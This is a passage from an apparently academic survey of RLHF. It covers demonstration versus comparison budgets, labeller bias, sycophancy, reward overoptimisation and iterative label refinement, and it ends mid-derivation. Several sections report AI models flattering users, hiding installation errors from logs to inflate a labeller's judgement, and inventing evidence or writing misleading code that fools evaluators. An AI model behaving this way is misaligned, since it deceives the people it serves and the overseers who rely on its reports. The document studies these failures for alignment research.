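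Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) ran a more systematic test on language models in *Balancing the Budget*. They fixed the training data budget and varied the split between examples for SFT and comparisons for methods such as DPO. Their experiments covered four tasks, several model sizes and different assumptions about what each kind of label costs.

With fewer than about 1,000 labelled examples, SFT alone worked best. With larger budgets, a mix of SFT and comparisons did better, and the best share for comparisons often rose as the budget grew. On tasks such as mathematics, moving a tenth of the budget or less to SFT improved results by 15–20% over using comparisons alone. The team attributes this to the difference between the way a pretrained model writes and the step-by-step solutions favoured in the comparisons.

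This is better evidence about cost than the earlier papers provide. Demonstrations are the better purchase for someone starting with a pretrained model and a small budget, and preferences become the better purchase once the model can already do the task passably. The best way to divide the budget must also depend on who is available to write demonstrations. If labellers could demonstrate a task only badly, as with the robot arm, it would probably make sense to shift spending to comparisons much sooner.

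### Getting a reward out of demonstrations

Demonstrations can be used to infer a reward as well as for imitation, which is the only use considered when they are contrasted with comparisons. The robot study inferred a reward from them, and this also works for language models. The method looks for the reward under which the demonstrations would have been likely.

Suppose that a reward $r$ leads to the model that RLHF would produce at its optimum, $\pi_r(y) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$. To make a labeller's demonstration $y_d$ as probable as possible under $\pi_r$, the developer adjusts the reward in the direction

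$$\nabla \log \pi_r(y_d) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\nabla r(y_d) - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_r}\big[\nabla r(y)\big]\Big).$$

The left term in the bracket raises the demonstration's score, and the other term lowers the scores of the model's own answers. Each demonstration therefore acts like a set of comparisons that the labeller's answer always wins, and the losing answers keep changing as the model improves.

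The automatic pairs in the Atari experiments were a crude version of this. They helped in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the demonstrator was far better than the untrained agent. They did harm in Breakout, where the best strategy is to dig a tunnel and bounce the ball around behind the wall of bricks, which the demonstrator never did. When a demonstration is mediocre, a rule that always prefers it teaches the reward model that mediocre play is good.

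Combining this with real comparisons is a natural way to limit the damage. *Joint Demonstration and Preference Learning Improves Policy Alignment with Human Feedback* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) trains one reward model to fit both the demonstrations and the labellers' choices, and updates the language model alongside it instead of in a separate stage. In its experiments, this outperformed the usual sequence, especially when good comparisons were scarce. That pattern would be expected, because a reward model trained on few comparisons has the most to learn from other evidence.

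*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai and Provilkov, 2025) uses no human comparisons. It trains a second model, the critic, to tell an expert's answer from the language model's. The language model earns a reward when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's. It can write out its reasoning before answering, but the expert data contain no reasoning to copy, so it has to discover what reasoning leads to answers like the expert's. On a number puzzle, mathematics problems and poetry writing, the method did better than other methods that have no answer checker. Poetry is a useful case because the difficulty is that nobody can specify the goal, and good demonstrations are plentiful.

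Whether a reward learned this way can take a model past its demonstrators depends on how much the reward can represent. The critic could in principle learn any difference between the two sets of answers, including the experts' characteristic mistakes. Once the model's answers fully match the experts', even a perfect critic can only guess which are which, and the model gets no signal to improve further. The robot's reward was much simpler, with terms for the target, the table and the block but none for shaky keyboard control, so training could treat the shaking as noise and teach the robot to move smoothly.

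Fitting a simple reward to demonstrations filters out only the mistakes that look like noise. Bıyık and colleagues cite evidence that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do. A driver who always pulls out a little too soon gives consistent demonstrations, so any method that fits a reward to them will infer that the driver likes pulling out early. To learn that the driver would prefer to wait longer, someone has to show them both manoeuvres and ask which is better.

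## When labellers cannot tell which answer is better

Most people who watch two driving manoeuvres can say which they would rather sit through, but a labeller who compares two answers about drug interactions may know nothing about the drugs and still have to pick one. How the labeller's mistakes affect the model depends mostly on whether they are random or systematic.

### Two labellers with the same accuracy

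Suppose a labeller always recognises the better of two answers but records the wrong choice 30% of the time, through haste or boredom. The better answer still wins 70% of comparisons. If three such labellers judge each pair and the majority decides, it wins

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 \approx 0.78$$

of the time. Training can cope with these flips even without a vote. Let $p$ be the share of careful labellers who would choose answer A, and $\varepsilon$ the share of choices that come out reversed. The recorded share for A is then

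$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.3$ this is $0.3 + 0.4p$, which is above one half exactly when $p$ is. The flips shrink the differences between scores but don't reverse them. A 95% preference becomes a 68% preference, and the gap in Bradley-Terry scores falls from 2.9 to 0.75. The developer can largely make up for this with a smaller $\beta$. The main drawback is that estimating $p$ as precisely as before takes at least six times as many comparisons.

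A labeller who makes no careless mistakes can still be biased. Suppose correctness adds 1.0 to an answer's score and a confident tone adds 1.5. A confident wrong answer then scores 1.5 and a hedged right one scores 1.0, so the labeller prefers the wrong answer $\sigma(0.5)$, or 62%, of the time. Because this is more than half, a majority vote among labellers with the same bias would pick the wrong answer even more often.

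| Labellers per pair | Right, with 30% random flips | Right, when a confident wrong answer meets a hedged right one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 38% |
| 3 | 78% | 32% |
| 9 | 90% | 22% |

The bias does harm only on some pairs. The labeller picks the right answer 73% of the time when both answers have the same tone, and 92% of the time when only the right one sounds confident. If tone is unrelated to correctness and half of all answers sound confident, this labeller picks the right answer in 69% of pairs with one right and one wrong answer. A developer who tested the two labellers on questions with known answers would therefore find almost no difference between them. Checking agreement would mislead the developer, because two labellers with random flips agree 58% of the time, while two with the bias agree 65% of the time and would look more reliable.

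Training on biased comparisons can still make a model more accurate, while also making it more overconfident. Suppose the model's answers start out evenly split between right and wrong, and half of each group are confident and half hedged. At the optimum of RLHF with $\beta = 1$, the share of right answers rises from 50% to 73%, and the share of confident ones rises from 50% to 82%.

The damage comes on questions where the model can't be both right and confident. Suppose that on one such question it gives a hedged right answer 80% of the time and a confident wrong one 20% of the time. The half-point advantage makes the confident answer win only 62% of comparisons, but training raises its share of the model's answers to 29% with $\beta = 1$ and to 97% with $\beta = 0.1$, which lets training optimize harder for the reward.

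### How far labellers agree

Agreement between labellers varied widely in the summarisation experiments, and it depends a lot on what people have to judge.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowdworkers to look for ten kinds of error in 900 answers, most of them written by language models. Their agreement, measured by Gwet's AC1 (where 1 is perfect agreement), ranged from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals. Checking a fact takes more work than recognising a refusal. *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022) reports lower figures for factual errors in summaries, using a different measure, Krippendorff's alpha. Annotators who had all passed a qualification test reached 0.53 on whether a summary had any factual error, but only 0.19 on whether it had an "intrinsic" one, which usually means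 that it distorts something in the source text.

Gwet's AC1 and alpha can give very different numbers for the same labels. Suppose two labellers each mark 5% of answers as wrong, but only 1% of answers are marked wrong by both. They give the same verdict on 92% of answers, nearly always because neither noticed a fault. AC1 is then 0.91, while alpha is about 0.16. High agreement about a rare fault may therefore only mean that the labellers didn't look carefully.

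### Confidence and length

Hosking and colleagues also tested the bias towards confidence directly. They gave models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, and had crowdworkers mark the errors. The researchers then checked 300 of the answers themselves. These are the shares of answers with a factual error, leaving out refusals:

| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers marked | Researchers marked |
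|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the answers became more assertive, the researchers found more errors and the crowdworkers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims, which may explain why the researchers found fewer errors in them, but not why the crowdworkers found more.

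Hosking and colleagues based their figures on about 60 answers per style, and they concede that they aren't strictly unbiased judges of their own experiment. But the crowdworkers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, and attention checks showed that nearly all of them were reading the answers. They probably lacked time, since they received 60 pence to check two answers for errors, which pays for less than three minutes at the study's typical hourly rate.

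A different group of crowdworkers rated the same sort of answers from 1 to 5 for overall quality, by their own standards. Refusing to answer lowered these scores most, and factual errors lowered them much less. Ratings of assertiveness and quality correlated at 0.68, but this alone can't show which causes which, since a good answer may also seem more assertive.

As in the summarisation experiments, people preferred longer answers until they became repetitive. This preference is a systematic error only when labellers reward length for its own sake. Hosking and colleagues mention an analysis of programming questions in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human-written ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. The analysts attributed this preference to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style.

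### Agreement with the user

*Sycophancy* is the tendency of a model to tell people what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five assistants tested. When a user challenged a correct answer by asking whether the model was sure, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

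To see whether labellers had encouraged this, the team took 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected for helpfulness. GPT-4 described how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and whether an answer matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model using these features predicted the labellers' choices correctly 71.3% of the time, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same comparisons, so the features captured most of what could be predicted.

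Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer labellers preferred, though not always the best. Truthfulness also helped an answer to win. The bias was modest, since no feature shifted the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points when the others stayed the same. But a 56% to 44% preference corresponds to a score difference of 0.24, and with the $\beta$ of 0.02 that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, the RLHF optimum multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by more than 100,000. The bias stays in check partly because training stops well short of the optimum and partly because the same labellers also reward other things.

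Sharma and colleagues then tested people's judgement on 266 misconceptions. Crowdworkers chose between an answer that convincingly endorsed the misconception and one that corrected it and explained why. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The test was severe because the crowdworkers couldn't look anything up and the team had picked the sycophantic answers from 4,096 samples for their persuasiveness. Anthropic's reward model for Claude 2, trained partly on human comparisons, scored the sycophantic answer higher than the explained correction for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. It scored the sycophantic answer higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time.

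Optimizing against that reward model had mixed effects. When the team sampled up to 32 answers and kept the one with the highest score, some kinds of sycophancy became less common. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model gave more biased feedback on users' work and repeated more of their mistakes. The model was already somewhat sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, which suggested that pretraining and SFT had contributed.

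Later work supports that suggestion. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in three open models whose developers had released a version from each training stage. They ran three tests on each model, for nine comparisons between the SFT version and the version after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In every case, the SFT model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of the later model's.

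This is good evidence that removing a bias from the comparisons wouldn't produce a model free of flattery, but weaker evidence that human preferences don't cause flattery. One of the three models was Tülu 3, whose SFT examples came mostly from other language models. If those models had learned to flatter through preference training, Tülu 3 would learn it from their examples. Yang and colleagues studied DPO and a related method, so their results may not carry over to RLHF against a reward model.

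*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines the comparisons in three datasets. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating than rejected ones on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between datasets. The largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Because some users are right, counting how often labellers prefer agreement overstates the bias.

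### When the user is the judge

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI accidentally released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's own account, says the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI had made several changes at once, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

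A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that the primary signal takes 1.0 from the score of a flattering answer and the users' ratings add 1.5. If the ratings have weight $w$ and the primary signal has weight $1-w$, flattery changes the total score by

$$-1.0\,(1-w) + 1.5\,w = 2.5\,w - 1.$$

Flattery costs the model points while $w$ is below 40% and earns them above that. A signal that is useful in small amounts can therefore reverse what the model learns when it gets more weight. (The numbers are invented, since OpenAI published no weights.)

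Unlike a user, a paid labeller usually judges an answer to somebody else's question. In Sharma and colleagues' experiment, for example, the crowdworkers were not the people who held the misconceptions. A user who clicks thumbs-up on a flattering answer is the person being flattered. The user also has no second answer to compare, no instructions about what to reward, and no obligation to rate anything. But users know what they wanted, while a labeller has to guess.

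So the episode is strong evidence about user feedback but only indirect evidence about labellers. OpenAI doesn't say in its account how much of the primary signal came from paid labellers' comparisons, so the account can't show that those labellers would have resisted flattery.

OpenAI's release of a sycophantic model shows how a shared bias can get past a developer's checks. The model did well in offline evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it early seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it anyway. Asking users whether they liked the model repeated the bias in the training signal.

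### When a higher score means a worse answer

Even perfect labellers wouldn't prevent the overoptimisation that Stiennon and colleagues saw in their summaries, because the reward model would still have to score answers unlike any the labellers had compared.

Measuring the effect with people would take an enormous number of judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model in place of people. They treated the scores of this "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project, as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher, and the team trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then trained a language model to score well on one of the smaller reward models and measured how its gold score changed.

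At first both scores rose. Then the gold score levelled off and fell while the other kept rising. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the new language model and the original. Two formulas fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The left formula applies when the developer samples $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score, and the right formula applies to reinforcement learning. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted separately for each case, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. Setting the derivatives to zero gives peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, respectively.

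For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gold score peaks at 1.0 when the developer picks the best of about 150 answers. It falls to 0.66 when the developer picks the best of 60,000, because the extra answers mostly provide more chances to find one that the small reward model overrates.

Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models did little better than chance. The team found no such simple formula for the effect of the number of comparisons, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also notes. A KL penalty didn't raise the gold score the model could reach at a given distance, and worked much like stopping training early, though the team warned that this might depend on their settings.

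The shape of the curves also says something about the kind of error involved. Suppose the small reward model's score is the gold score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both with normal distributions and an average of zero. An answer that scores $\hat{x}$ then has an expected gold score of

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}\,\hat{x}.$$

If the two variances are equal, the developer gets half the improvement that the score indicates. But the gold score still rises whenever the other score does, so this sort of noise can make the improvement smaller than expected but can't make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues think declines in the gold score come mainly from answers unlike those in the training comparisons. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, for example, a reward model might keep rewarding length after extra length has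 stopped helping. In other experiments with InstructGPT's setup, they had seen models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

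A common remedy is to collect new comparisons on the model's latest answers and retrain the reward model, so that it trains on the unfamiliar answers it was overrating. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same, dividing the training into $k$ rounds adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score.

This works because the gold model is correct by definition, which Gao and colleagues name as their main limitation. In real training, the reward model can mispredict what labellers prefer, and labellers can prefer a wrong answer. More comparisons reduce only the first kind of error. If labellers prefer confident mistakes, a better reward model will predict that preference more accurately, and the language model will learn it more thoroughly.

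### When the judge sees only part of the work

A labeller with good judgement may also be wrong because they cannot see some of the evidence. In an early experiment with human feedback, a simulated robot hand learned to look as if it was grasping a ball. The people judging it believed that it was, because they saw only a camera's view.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF does in such cases. Let $G(s)$ be the true value of everything the model did, $s$, and let $o$ be the part the labeller sees. The labeller has to guess the rest, and gives probability $B(s' \mid o)$ to each course of events $s'$ that could lie behind it. If each course of events always looks the same to the labeller, the reward model learns

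$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o)\, G(s')$$

up to a constant. RLHF therefore maximises how good the work looks, given what the labeller assumes about the hidden part.

Their main example is an assistant that installs software. The labeller reads a log, but the assistant can add a command that keeps error messages out of it. Suppose that a failed installation is worth −5, a failed installation with hidden errors is worth −6, and not trying is worth 0. If the log shows an error, the labeller gives −5. If the log contains nothing about the software, the labeller has to decide whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried. A labeller who gives each possibility a 50% chance scores the log at −3. Hiding the error thus earns two more points than showing it, although the real outcome is worse. Showing the error scores higher only if the labeller is more than 83% sure that a log like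 this means a hidden failure.

Suspicious labellers can also make the assistant worse. In another example, the software reports errors but prints nothing when installation succeeds. A labeller who takes the lack of output as a sign that the assistant did nothing will push the assistant to print long logs that nobody wants. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked, leaving no time to plan what comes next.

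They call the hidden errors *deceptive inflation* and the long logs *overjustification*. Their central theorem applies when what labellers see is fully determined by what happened. It compares a truly best model with a worse one that RLHF would favour over it, even with unlimited comparisons. The favoured model must either make labellers overestimate it more, or sacrifice real value so that they underestimate it less. The proof also covers DPO. "Deceptive" here means that training rewards behaviour that gives labellers a false belief, and doesn't imply intent.

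More labels can't help, since every labeller reads the same log. In three of four toy cases, accounting for exactly what labellers see and assume led to the best behaviour where ordinary RLHF had failed. In the fourth, different true values would have produced exactly the same choices, so no method could have recovered the right values from the comparisons alone. The experiments used tiny problems and a simulated labeller whose beliefs were known, and no developer has that knowledge about real people. But they show that the problem follows from the training objective and can arise even when labellers are careful.

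### An experiment on being misled

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model better at fooling people. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote Python programs. Both tasks had known right answers, so the team could count how often people misjudged the model's work.

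For the questions, the team tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences collected on the website Chatbot Arena. For the programs, the reward depended on whether a program passed the two easiest tests in the dataset, because people in a pilot study had typically written two or three simple tests.

The team then hired 35 readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students with programming experience. Readers had three minutes per question and could see the full passage, while programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. The team paid them more for correct verdicts.

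| Task and reward | Rise in approval of the model's answers | Verdicts that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

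Human approval of the models' answers rose, but their accuracy hardly changed. After one kind of training, readers' verdicts were less accurate than chance. The trained models invented statistics, picked supportive quotations out of context and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their wrong programs were harder to read but often passed all the evaluators' tests. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests, so their mistakes weren't due to less effort. When the team trained models on actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and people were fooled far less often, so the original reward seemed to be the problem.

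The readers' task was very hard from the start. Reading 5,000 tokens at an ordinary speed takes about a quarter of an hour, five times as long as they were given. Wen and colleagues chose the time limit to resemble real labelling, and they accept that more skilled people might do better.

### A critique of the experiment

The paper's importance depends on its claim that standard training produced the misleading behaviour unintentionally. Fluri, Chandna and Carroll dispute this in the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). They had meant to build on the work, and while rerunning it they noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

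They traced this to the code. During training, the program cut each story off after fewer than 500 tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the questions. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the language model's argument, not the story. The language model therefore usually lacked the information to work out the right answer, and the reward model had too little to recognise it. In terms of the earlier example, only persuasiveness affected the score.

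The critics then fixed the question-answering setup that used the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%, the level expected from guessing.

The critics had changed several things at once, so to help isolate the cause they also ran the new setup with the shortened stories. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows how much the missing text mattered. But it didn't fall as the reward rose, as it had when they reran the original code. The change of model or the added reasoning must explain part of that difference, and the critics didn't have the computing time to find out which.

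The critique also repaired only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether people would still accept more wrong answers from the repaired model. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the prompts and limited the length of solutions, which might encourage dense, unreadable programs. Most prompts were intact, though, so the programming result looks less vulnerable. Fluri and colleagues agree that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in real products through user feedback. They question how strongly it happens when developers train on annotators' judgements.

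The original team replied that cutting off long texts is common in popular training software, and that developers without a frontier laboratory's computing power may face the same problem. They had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document for every answer. They stand by the claim that the misleading behaviour was unintended, but accept that people can disagree about what counts as unintended.

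The reply is reasonable about the judge, since labellers often can't check a long source and a reward model that learns from them will share that weakness to some degree. But the reply is less convincing about the language model, because a labeller's lack of time is no reason to hide the story from it. In the original setup, the model rarely had the information to answer correctly, so it could gain little by being right. In ordinary training it would often have that information, and the repaired run suggests that even an imperfect reward model can then make it more accurate. The human study still shows that experienced readers and programmers accept more wrong answers from a model trained to satisfy a weak judge. Finding out how often standard RLHF has that effect would require testing people on the repaired model's answers under the same time limits.

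## Training when demonstrations and comparisons are both unreliable

People who can't write a good answer to a prompt often struggle to judge one too, so a developer may have to train on both poor demonstrations and poor comparisons. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) tested this case in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* by running SFT on unreliable demonstrations, then DPO on unreliable comparisons, mostly on tasks where they could check the final answers.

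### Small models in place of labellers

Most of the experiments used small language models as the labellers. For each task, the team split the training data in half. They used the first half, with its correct answers, to train one small model to write answers and a second model of the same size to choose between two answers. The second model was trained on pairs of one correct answer and one answer from a half-trained version of the first model. The first model then answered the prompts in the second half of the data, and the team used SFT to train a larger pretrained model on those answers.

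The team tried four combinations of task, supervisor and student, using three tasks and models with 2, 7 and 70 billion parameters. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and the team marked each answer by its final number. For BIRD, a text-to-SQL dataset, they ran each query and checked the result. Jin and colleagues found many faulty queries in BIRD, so its answer key is only roughly correct. SaferPaca mixes ordinary instructions with unsafe requests that a model should refuse, and GPT-4o judged how often the model's answers beat reference answers.

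After SFT, the large model did better in every combination than the small model it had imitated, another case of weak-to-strong generalisation. But it still did much worse than the same model trained on correct answers, which left a lot of room for preference training to improve it.

DPO brought little or no improvement in any combination of task and models. On GSM8K, for example, with the 2-billion-parameter model supervising the 7-billion-parameter one, accuracy was 35.9% after one round of DPO and 34.1% after four.

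To find out which labels caused the failure, the team replaced the small judge with one that looked up the right answer and always chose correctly. DPO then improved the model, whether SFT had used all the unreliable demonstrations or only the correct ones. So the bad comparisons were enough to stop DPO from helping. The team didn't test good demonstrations with bad comparisons, so the experiment can't show how much the poor starting point contributed.

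### Too little correction or too much

Ye and colleagues trace the failure to the KL penalty, whose strength is $\beta$. Weakening the penalty consistently improved results when the judge was perfect. With the unreliable judge, a weak penalty made the model worse than it was after SFT, which they attribute to overoptimisation. Only a narrow range of stronger penalties gave any improvement with this judge.

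The formula for the optimum of preference training shows why neither setting works well. Suppose each question has one right and one wrong answer, and their scores, based on the judge's choices, differ by one point. On the first question below, SFT has taught the model a mistake, but the judge prefers the right answer. On the second, the model is usually right, but the judge prefers the wrong answer.

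| | Right after SFT | Right with $\beta = 3$ | Right with $\beta = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge prefers the right answer | 20% | 26% | 88% |
| Judge prefers the wrong answer | 80% | 74% | 12% |

A strong penalty for departing from the demonstration-trained model limits the damage from a judge's errors, but it leaves mistakes learned from the demonstrations nearly untouched. With a weak penalty, training corrects those mistakes, but the judge's errors ruin other answers. A model trained on poor demonstrations needs many large corrections, and a penalty strong enough to make a poor judge tolerable prevents them.

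### Iterative label refinement

The team's alternative, iterative label refinement (ILR), uses comparisons to repair the demonstrations. Each round goes as follows:

1. The developer splits the demonstrations into two halves at random.
2. The developer runs SFT on each half separately, which produces two models.
3. Each model answers the prompts in the half it was not trained on. On its own half, it would be likely to repeat mistakes it had memorised.
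4. The labeller sees the existing answer to a prompt beside the new proposal and picks the better one. In the simulations, the judge only compared answers that differed enough, for instance in their final number.
5. Preferred proposals replace the old answers, up to a limit of 15% of the dataset per round. If the labeller prefers more proposals than that, the most confident choices go first.
6. The developer runs SFT on the whole updated dataset, starting again from the pretrained model.

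Starting again, with no penalty for moving away from the old model, means the new model can differ a lot from one that learned the earlier mistakes. The team found that one round of ILR moved the model much further from the original SFT model than one round of DPO did. ILR also doesn't turn the comparisons into a score for the model to maximise. A wrong choice puts one bad answer into the dataset, and SFT had already proved fairly tolerant of bad answers.

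For a worked case, suppose that 60% of the demonstrations and 65% of the proposals are right, and that their errors are independent. Both answers are right for 39% of prompts, and exactly one is right for 47%. If the labeller picks the right answer in 70% of these mixed pairs, and every preferred proposal goes in, the share of right answers in the data becomes

$$0.39 + 0.7 \times 0.47 \approx 0.72.$$

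If the labeller is right in only 40% of mixed pairs, the share falls to 58%, below where it started. (With the 15% limit, either change would take more than one round.)

The accuracy the labeller needs to improve the data depends on the quality of the proposals. Ye and colleagues write that choosing the better answer more than half the time is enough, but the break-even point in the example is 45%, because the proposals are already better than the demonstrations. If only half of the proposals were right, the labeller would have to be right 60% of the time to avoid making the data worse.

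The gain also depends heavily on the demonstrations and proposals having independent errors. Suppose instead that the proposals are right wherever the demonstrations are, and on another 5% of prompts. Then only 5% of pairs contain one right and one wrong answer, and the same labeller, who picks the right one 70% of the time, raises the share of right answers from 60% to 63.5%. This is roughly what would happen if labellers shared their mistakes and the models learned them. Splitting the data stops a model from repeating an error it saw on the same prompt, but a misconception common to all the labellers would appear in both halves.

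ILR beat DPO in all four combinations. The gain was modest in the GSM8K setting above, where accuracy peaked at 38.5% in the third round. The team also tested versions of DPO that borrowed parts of ILR, such as samples from models trained on separate halves of the data, or comparisons between demonstrations and proposals. These versions ended at 33.4% and 34.8% after four rounds, compared with 37.9% for ILR, so ILR's advantage seems to come from how it uses the comparisons.

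### Refinement without a judge

When Ye and colleagues replaced a fixed share of answers each round without consulting the judge, performance got worse in all four settings. They suggest that the cause may be *model collapse*, the gradual decline of models that learn from their own unfiltered output. A developer might still consider replacing every demonstration to save the labeller's time if the proposals are better on average. In the example, doing so would give 65%, but that figure assumes the quality of the proposals stays fixed.

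Other results suggest that training needs some way to select among the model's answers, but not necessarily a labeller. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) fine-tunes a pretrained model on its own labels, chosen for how well they fit together. On three tasks, including checking GSM8K solutions, this matched training on correct labels and beat training on crowdsourced ones. On average, an assistant trained this way matched one trained on commercial-quality human labels, though it did worse at mathematics and coding. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that the missing supervision comes from pretraining, since the model's measure of coherence depends on the text it learned from.

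Rewarding a model based on its own outputs doesn't always work. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning that rewarded a model for its own certainty led to collapse in every setting tested. Rewarding agreement with the majority of the model's answers worked only for models already specialised in mathematics.

*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* studies a related kind of refinement, in which a strong model sees some weak labels and writes new ones without any comparisons. It proves that, under its assumptions, some error remains however much data the developer collects. The model has to infer from flawed examples which task the labels are meant to demonstrate, and it keeps giving some probability to the wrong task. The proof doesn't cover ILR, where a labeller can reject the new answer.

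### The same test with hurried people

Ye and colleagues then replaced the small models with online workers. The workers wrote answers to 1,000 instructions from the Alpaca dataset, spending one to two minutes on each, and then compared pairs of answers, spending 30 to 60 seconds on each pair. They weren't allowed to search the web or use a chatbot. The team trained a 70-billion-parameter model on the written answers, then ran two rounds each of ILR and DPO, with 1,000 comparisons per round for each method. GPT-4o judged the results.

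One instruction asked for an explanation of "random forest". A worker described a natural forest that is missing from maps. The model trained on the other half of the data described a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, and the worker who compared the two answers chose the model's. The model had evidently kept what it learned about the term in pretraining, although its labellers were a poor source on the subject. It is unclear whether the worker who compared the answers knew the term or just found the model's answer more convincing.

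ILR again did better than DPO. In both rounds, workers preferred the model's answer to a human one with at least moderate confidence on more than 20% of questions, though they chose model answers less often in the second round. The team suggests that the model's answers may have become harder to judge in the short time available, or may not have been good enough to be chosen consistently.

But DPO did help in this experiment. With a weak penalty, the model improved quickly and then levelled off, and with a strong one it improved slowly. Ye and colleagues say this pattern most resembles their simulations with poor demonstrations and reliable comparisons, and conclude that people can judge Alpaca answers fairly well even in a hurry. The human study therefore supports using comparisons to repair demonstrations, but it doesn't confirm that DPO fails when people's comparisons are bad. Time pressure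 may also cause different mistakes than a lack of ability does.

### Preference methods that expect wrong labels

Plain DPO treats every comparison as correct, so a fairer opponent for ILR might be a version that allows for mistakes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the loss for one of these, robust DPO or rDPO. If $\ell(y_w, y_l)$ is the DPO loss for a pair and labellers reverse a share $\varepsilon$ of their choices, the corrected loss is

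$$\ell_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(y_w, y_l) - \varepsilon\,\ell(y_l, y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

To see why it works, write $\ell_+$ for the loss with the true label and $\ell_-$ for the loss with the label reversed. The recorded label is true with probability $1-\varepsilon$, so the average corrected loss is

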